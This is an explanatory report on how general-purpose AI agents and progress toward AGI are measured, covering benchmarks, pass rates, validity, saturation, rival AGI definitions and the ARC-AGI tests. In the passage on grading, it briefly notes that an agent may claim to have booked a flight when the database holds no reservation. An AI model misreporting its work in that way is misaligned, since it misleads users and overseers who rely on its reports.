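# Measuring and monitoring the emergence of general-purpose agentic AI capabilities

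## Agents, benchmarks and what a capability test measures

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that carries out the actions the model writes down. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Given a short instruction, such an agent can repair a faulty program, research a question on the web or operate a desktop application. A general-purpose agent can do many unrelated kinds of work without a separate design for each.

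AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups test agents to learn what they can do and how quickly that is changing. Policy increasingly depends on the results. A 2025 call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes companies' "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a certain step, such as pausing the training of more powerful models, if their systems reach a stated level of ability. Such promises require a way to measure that ability, and the foundation doubted that evaluation methods were mature enough. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST sought comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

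### Degrees of agency and generality

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that even leading companies use it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A fixed script that calls a language model at one step and then books a meeting would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

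One way to avoid the dispute is to ask how agentic a system is. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers a system more agentic when its goals and surroundings are more complex, when it plans and adapts more independently, and when it acts more directly. By that standard, software that breaks into a network on its own is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker.

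Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn the idea into four scales, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so that control over a simulation rates lower than the same degree of control over physical things. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must sequence and balance. Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, through several domains that call on different abilities, up to every cognitive task that people perform. They rated four systems:

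| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not test results, and newer systems have long since surpassed both language models. Still, they show why nobody can rank systems from least to most agentic on a single scale. The Waymo car acts with less supervision and more physical effect than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but it can only drive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same model can have very different profiles depending on the tools people attach to it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level competence across most cognitive tasks, would sit near the top of the generality scale, though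 researchers have not agreed on the threshold.

### One agentic test from start to finish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for agents, contains 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and data science. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task includes a written instruction, a software environment in which the agent works, tests that check the result, and a reference solution that shows a valid approach.

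Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, outlines a small task of this type. The agent has to find and fix a flaw in login code that lets visitors in with an empty password.

The tester first puts the code in a container, a self-enclosed copy of a computer system, so that every attempt starts from the same state. A language model on its own can only produce text, so the tester also needs a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a request to read the files in the login folder. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model replies with its next action. In the login task, the model might read code, edit a line, run the tests, read an error message and edit again. Because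 the harness determines what the model can see and do, the score measures the model and the harness together.

Before the real test, testers tune the agent, for example by rewording the prompt, adding a tool or allowing more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). This tuning is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, advises testers to tune on separate practice tasks, because tuning on the test tasks would fit the agent to those particular tasks and inflate its score. Testers then run the agent on the test tasks, with a token budget for each task and a set number of runs.

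The agent stops when it reports that it has finished or when the budget runs out. A grader, usually a program, then examines the outcome, which is the state the agent left the environment in. The agent's own report is not enough, because a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the login task, Anthropic's sketch lists two required tests, which check that the code now rejects an empty password and a missing one. A patch that refused every password would pass both. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, guards against such patches by counting a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

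Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, used about eight runs for each pairing of agent and task. Suppose an agent fixes the login flaw in 75% of attempts. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds, called pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, called pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 is useful when a programmer can pick out the attempt that works, and pass^3 when a customer needs the agent to work every time. A benchmark average doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent can average 75% by solving three quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never, which gives a pass^3 of 75%, or by solving every task in 75% of attempts, which gives a pass^3 of about 42%.

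Testers judge whether a score is high by comparing it with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues used professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. On the longer tasks, they worked in the same environment as the agents, had their screens and audio recorded, and earned bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues define a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. By this measure, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats took 56 minutes.

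These baselines are less reliable than they appear when given in minutes. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the times come from those successes. *Think Fast* (2026) notes that in HCAST, the largest task set in the METR study, the published time for a task nobody has completed is its creator's forecast. The choice of people matters even more. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. A claim of "human-level" performance therefore means little unless the tester specifies the comparison group.

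### What a score is evidence of

A pass shows that the agent fixed one login flaw, but people usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent is good at software security. Whether a pass supports that broader conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers intend it to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) divides this requirement into two for agents. Task validity means that an agent should succeed at the task if and only if it has the target ability. A test lacks task validity if an agent can succeed by copying the correct fix from the project's public history. Outcome validity means that an agent should receive a passing score if and only if it has succeeded at the task. A test lacks outcome validity if it passes the patch that refuses every password.

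Researchers can also check tests against one another. Tests of mathematical reasoning should give broadly similar results, and should agree less closely with tests of unrelated abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls the first property convergent validity and the second discriminant validity, terms taken from psychology.

Benchmark makers often skip such checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth of the articles did not define what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The sample ends in 2024, before Terminal-Bench appeared, so newer agent benchmarks may do better.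 Uncertainty estimates matter most when a benchmark has few tasks. For an agent that passes half of 89 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 89), or about 5 percentage points, so a lead of 3 or 4 points over another agent could easily be due to chance.

Contamination can also make a score misleading. If the test items were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Reusing old material raises this risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Benchmark makers usually guard against contamination by keeping test items secret. Open Philanthropy asks them to hold back a representative private set of items and to compare scores on the private and public parts, and METR keeps the content of most of its tasks private.

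Even a clean and valid benchmark becomes less useful when it saturates. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and statistically indistinguishable. If the top models cluster at a low score, they call it stagnation, which better models may end. A benchmark on which models have reached human level isn't necessarily saturated, since the models can all beat people and still differ from each other. To measure the clustering, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by its standard error, call the result R, and compute exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the benchmark no longer separates the top models.

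By this index, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks examined are saturated, but that share depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the index treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a 400-question test, the index is about 0.96 ("very high"). Counting all 400 questions lowers it to about 0.44 ("moderate"). Varying the settings in this way changed the order of the benchmarks little but moved more than half of them to a different band, so the ranking deserves more trust than the saturated share.

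### Showing that a system can, and showing that it cannot

An agent that fixes the login flaw has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have had a poor prompt, too few tokens or the wrong tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. In its best example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw, in a security benchmark. With a new harness, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The model is now old, but the example still shows how much results depend on the testers' setup. Anthropic also warns that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task.

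By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treated the asymmetry as widely accepted, adding that a claim of inability "is only as good as the effort spent asking". Negative results can still be useful. Barnett and Thiergart grant that where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators only have to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the dangerous ability. They think this is possible in principle but doubt that current evaluations manage it. A negative result is best read as showing what a particular team failed to draw out with its tools and budget, and it is reassuring to the extent that nobody else could try harder.

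Trying hard to get the best performance from an agent is expensive across hundreds of tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) therefore argues for small samples, in which a person can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server. This gives a better idea of the most a system can do, but testers still need many tasks to measure its average performance.

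### Why "general" is hard to measure

Every benchmark samples a few tasks from a much larger set of possible ones, and the sample can be unrepresentative even in a narrow field. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers. A fair sample of "most cognitive tasks" is even harder to draw, because no list of those tasks exists.

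Anyone who builds a test of general capability has to decide which tasks to include, such as whether to count physical work, and how much weight to give each one. An economist might weight tasks by the wages people earn for them, and a psychologist by the mental abilities they require. Two reasonable weightings can rank the same systems differently, and further testing can't determine which weighting is right.

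The choice of tasks matters because the results of Kwa and colleagues suggest that a system that does well at one kind of task may not do well at others. Their tasks mostly concern software, and all can be scored automatically. Even so, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing surroundings or scarce resources, than on tidy tasks of equal length. The length of task that agents could finish also differed by a large factor between domains, so an excellent result in programming is weak evidence that an agent can negotiate a contract.

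Researchers tracking general capability have proposed measuring different things. Some compare AI systems, ability by ability, with a profile of human cognition. Others test how quickly a system learns a new task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of tasks that an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Other researchers study the work that AI actually does in firms and laboratories. Those most concerned with danger watch for specified abilities as warning signs that would oblige a developer or a government to act if they appeared.

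## Comparing AI with a profile of human abilities

Human beings are the only known example of general intelligence, so many researchers take human abilities as the standard for AGI. In their view, a system is generally competent when it can match people across the whole range of mental abilities, including memory, perception and learning as well as mathematics and programming, where AI already excels. Psychologists have spent more than a century classifying these abilities and devising tests for them, so AI researchers have many methods to borrow. Supporters of this approach still disagree about which people to compare a system with, how many abilities it must match, and whether strength in one can offset weakness in another.

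### Rival definitions and their thresholds

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a team at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas in *Position*. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) compared the definitions of AI companies in *Pathways to AGI*. Between them, the two reviews include these thresholds:

| Who proposed or used it | What a system must do |
|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel, who popularised the term | Perform the cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
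| Shanahan | Learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human |
| Google | Be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks |
| Microsoft, describing common usage | Match human performance at all tasks |
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
| Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (for "transformative AI") | Get hired and do the work in half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without revealing that it is an AI |
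| Microsoft and OpenAI, in leaked documents | Generate $100 billion in profits |

A system that equalled people at most cognitive tasks would satisfy Google's definition, but not OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform people, or the one Microsoft describes, which covers every task. Economic thresholds depend on more than ability. Morris and colleagues point out that legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of a job, and that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear market value. Profit is an even poorer guide. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

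### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. Inspired by the levels of automation used for self-driving cars, it rates a system's performance relative to people's and separately records whether its abilities are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
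| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing would be compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 could write short essays at Level 2 but handled mathematics and factual questions at Level 1, so Morris and colleagues rated them Level 1, "Emerging AGI". They consider Level 2, "Competent AGI", the closest match to many earlier ideas of AGI.

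Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as all or nothing. A system that can do a dozen unrelated jobs has to share a column with either a chess program or a system that can do nearly everything. In response, they proposed a scale of generality with intermediate steps.

Autonomy has a separate scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is a fully autonomous agent. At levels 1 to 4, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work. Greater ability makes more autonomy feasible, but people still choose how much to allow. For example, a hospital could use an Expert-level system only to answer doctors' questions.

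Morris and colleagues supplied no test for the grid. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps too. They say a tester can refute a claim that a system has reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This is harder in practice, because the system may fail only because the tester elicited its abilities poorly.

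### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to a usable test by defining AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it to some degree.

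Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, which makes the total a percentage:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
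| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
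| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The points in each domain are divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. Graders can test a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed dataset, which rarely covers a whole ability. They also advise graders to reword questions in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. However, this flexibility means that two graders can reach different totals.

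Khoja and Hiscott (2025) interpret GPT-5's score as "roughly halfway to AGI" in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Khoja also co-authored the definition. The remaining points are not equally hard to gain, however. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to supply most of them, but think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The project has not published the scores needed to track this forecast. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

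### How a total can hide a missing ability

Suppose one system earns 90% of the marks in every domain, and another earns full marks in nine domains but 1% in long-term memory storage.

| | Even system | Forgetful system |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other nine domains | 90% | 100% |
| Long-term memory storage | 90% | 1% |
| Ordinary average (the AGI score) | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 90% | 63% |
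| Harmonic mean | 90% | 9% |

The two systems get the same AGI score because no single domain can lower the total by more than 10 points. A client who had spent a week explaining a project would notice the difference, since the first system would remember most of the week and the second almost none. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, describing a system that scores 90% but has "amnesia", and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

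Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to change the arithmetic instead. The three averages in the table belong to one family:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here *s*₁ to *s_n* are the scores in the *n* domains. M_p is the ordinary average when *p* is 1, the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the more a weak domain pulls the result down. Fourati averages M_p over every *p* from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

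These figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on how zeros are handled. The geometric mean of any profile that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, whose size affects the result. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but replacing its memory score of zero with 1% would give about 39%. Fourati also cites as support GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. Those scores are closer to 24% than to the ordinary average, but a share of puzzles solved and a share of human abilities are not measured on the same scale, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Fourati's objection to adding up the domains still holds, because any single number involves a decision about how far strengths can make up for weaknesses.

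### Placing a system among people

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. Speed isn't a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it too.

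Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, vary the format and difficulty, and ask an independent party to audit the tasks and results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. A system that beat 620 out of 1,000 people at reasoning would be at the 62nd percentile.

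Comparing a system with a sample of people improves on a grader's judgement because it shows how much people differ. It also makes the choice of cut-off more visible. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample and would probably do well in many real situations. But this is a much higher standard than being as capable as a typical human, because few people would meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten. The share is higher in practice because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others. Even so, if scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

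Sample size limits what the comparison can show at the top of the range. If a system beats all 1,000 people tested, up to 3 in every 1,000 people in the wider population could still beat it, at 95% confidence. No sample can therefore show that a system has reached Morris and colleagues' Level 5, which requires it to outperform everyone.

The framework is still a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues present are of hypothetical systems. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient for scoring real ones. To get better tests, Google DeepMind held a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 1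 June. One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), presents an "Optimizer Benchmark" for executive functions. Entrants could try out their tests on current models, but the announcement did not ask them to recruit a representative human sample, which a new test needs in order to show where a system falls within the range of human performance.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

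A test that isolates an ability in people may not isolate it in a machine. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, people complete a pattern of shapes. Most people see the shapes without effort, so the test measures how well they reason. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people when given the images, but score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given text descriptions of the same problems. A low score on the original version therefore reflects a model's vision more than its reasoning.

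Psychologists identified the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities from patterns in how people differ, but machines may not differ from one another in the same ways. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the literature on human intelligence testing, where the phrase already has a technical meaning. Morris and colleagues also caution that tests designed for people may lack construct validity when applied to computers.

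Supporters reply that they judge what a system can do, not how it does it. A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation will fail at tasks that depend on remembering it, whatever its internal design. Burnell and colleagues also ask for several kinds of task per faculty, which would expose a problem like the one with the matrices. These are good answers when a system plainly fails, but they work less well for a middling score, because it is unclear which real tasks a system at, say, the 40th percentile for attention could not do. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have yet to establish how the faculties relate to practical work.

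### Who sets the weights?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain the same weight to reward breadth, but they say other weights could be reasonable. The choice has a large effect on the total. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If speed were left out instead, as in Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties, it would score 60%.

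The ranking of the two models is much more reliable, because GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains and no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The scores therefore give good reason to think GPT-5 is more capable across the domains, even though they are poor evidence of how far it is from AGI.

### Does a missing ability matter if a tool supplies it?

An AI system that can't form lasting memories can keep notes in a file, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a weakness without fixing it. Giving a model ever longer records of past work takes a lot of computation and can overload its attention. They also judge that this approach fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

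Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use and outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They recognise the drawback that a system can look up a historical date by searching, without remembering it. They compare treating this as memory to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

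The better approach depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants to know whether a system can manage a month-long project should allow the notes file, while a researcher who wants to know why it fails in the third week should also test it without the file. Hendrycks and colleagues' doubt about long projects is a prediction that testers could check by running the same month-long task with and without the file.

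### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading language models already were AGI. They considered generality the essential property of AGI, and these models could discuss almost any topic, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality has to come with adequate performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough.

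Models have improved greatly since then, and people are making the claim again. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra meets the definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. That definition is undemanding, as it describes systems that are effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester also says that today's models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months, a weakness similar to the one that led GPT-5 to score zero for memory storage.

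A better argument that AI has already reached general intelligence starts from the unevenness of human abilities. People with severe amnesia can reason, talk and solve problems, and few would deny that they have general intelligence, so a score of zero for memory should not rule it out in a machine. The example shows that general intelligence is compatible with an uneven profile, but not that such a system could replace a colleague, since a person with severe amnesia would struggle in many jobs too. People who disagree about whether the system is general may agree on everything it can do but mean different things by "general".

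*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines which definitions of AGI could settle such a dispute. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent judges could agree on the result, whether the definition requires breadth that a claimant can't adjust afterwards, whether it takes a position on autonomy, whether it specifies the people or other standard for comparison, and whether its rule stays stable over time. OpenAI's definition, which refers to "economically valuable work", rates partial on all five. The popular definition of AGI as beating humans at cognitive tasks rates low on breadth, autonomy and comparison group, because a claimant can choose favourable tasks and humans.

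Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the popular, performance-based definition supports it. The Levels grid, the Hendrycks definition and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills do not, and the economic definition is inconclusive without evidence that AI can replace workers. One person made the ratings, no second rater has checked them, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so they do not settle whether a late-2026 system qualifies. They do show that the claim depends heavily on the word "many", when most of the rival definitions require "most" or "all".

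### Should people stop using the term?

Some would rather drop the term "AGI" than keep arguing about it. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's chief executive has publicly questioned its usefulness. On this view, the term mixes description with value judgement, and more test results can't resolve a disagreement about values. Companies also have a financial stake in where the threshold for AGI is set. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest treating AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that the "winning" company can declare.

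The main argument for keeping the term AGI is that it already has legal and financial consequences. Under the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. If researchers abandoned the term, courts and companies would still have to decide what it means, but with less help from researchers.

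Many purposes do not require a definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define several kinds of dangerous AI, including systems that could create a pandemic pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and note that these could arrive before or after AGI. A safety rule can refer to those abilities directly. But a contract that gives a company different rights once AGI exists needs a definition accepted by both parties and a test outside either party's control.

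## Testing how quickly a system learns something new

A profile of abilities records what a system can do, but not how much data and training it needed to do it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this omission makes most tests of machine intelligence misleading, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program can play chess very well and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

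### Skill relative to what it cost

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill across a range of tasks. The skill counts for more if the system started with little relevant knowledge, had little practice, and faced tasks very different from those it had practised. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five rounds and the other after 500. The first has shown more intelligence by this definition, unless she already knew a similar game.

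ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run tests based on this idea, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. A system that needed a million practice examples for each new job might meet OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, but not this one.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet's definition also does not count knowledge itself. A patient, for example, wants a doctor who knows the right treatment, however many textbooks she needed to learn it. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a system will handle problems that nobody prepared it for.

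### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids might contain several green outlines, and the second grids might be the same except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. The solver would then have to fill the closed outlines in the new grid with yellow and leave those with gaps unchanged.

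The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, which limits the advantage of prior knowledge. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the solver gets only a few examples. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but required more reasoning steps. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

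Developers can undermine both versions by having a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then training it on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of such puzzles, the model would have little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes that developers' training had this effect, whether or not they intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the ARC colour for each number in the grid, although the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or its colour code.

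ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the objective. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply.

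One public ARC-AGI-3 game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover what the controls do, how the guards and patrols behave and what counts as winning, then combine these lessons over nine levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of the 13 people who tried the game finished it.

The foundation keeps 110 of the games private. It made them harder than the public ones and gave them largely different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less. The designers also checked that games weren't variants of one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

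### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each completed level:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The human figure is the upper median among people who completed the level, such as the third-best of four or five. A level score can't exceed 1.15, which prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result, and an unfinished level scores zero. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more.

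Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level and weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 (4 before the cap) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Stopped at 250 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 43%. Testers stopped the agent on level 5 when it reached the limit of five times the human number of actions, which they set to save money. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

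This rule covers only part of Chollet's definition. It counts the experience an agent gains inside a game, but not the experience its developer supplied in training, which outsiders can't observe. Private, unusual games are meant to make up for this.

### How long each version lasted

| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
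| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% (May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, September 2026) |

Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to over 90% in about 16 months, and OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives a newer result of 95.0%. The record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8% until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra doubled that score less than two months later.

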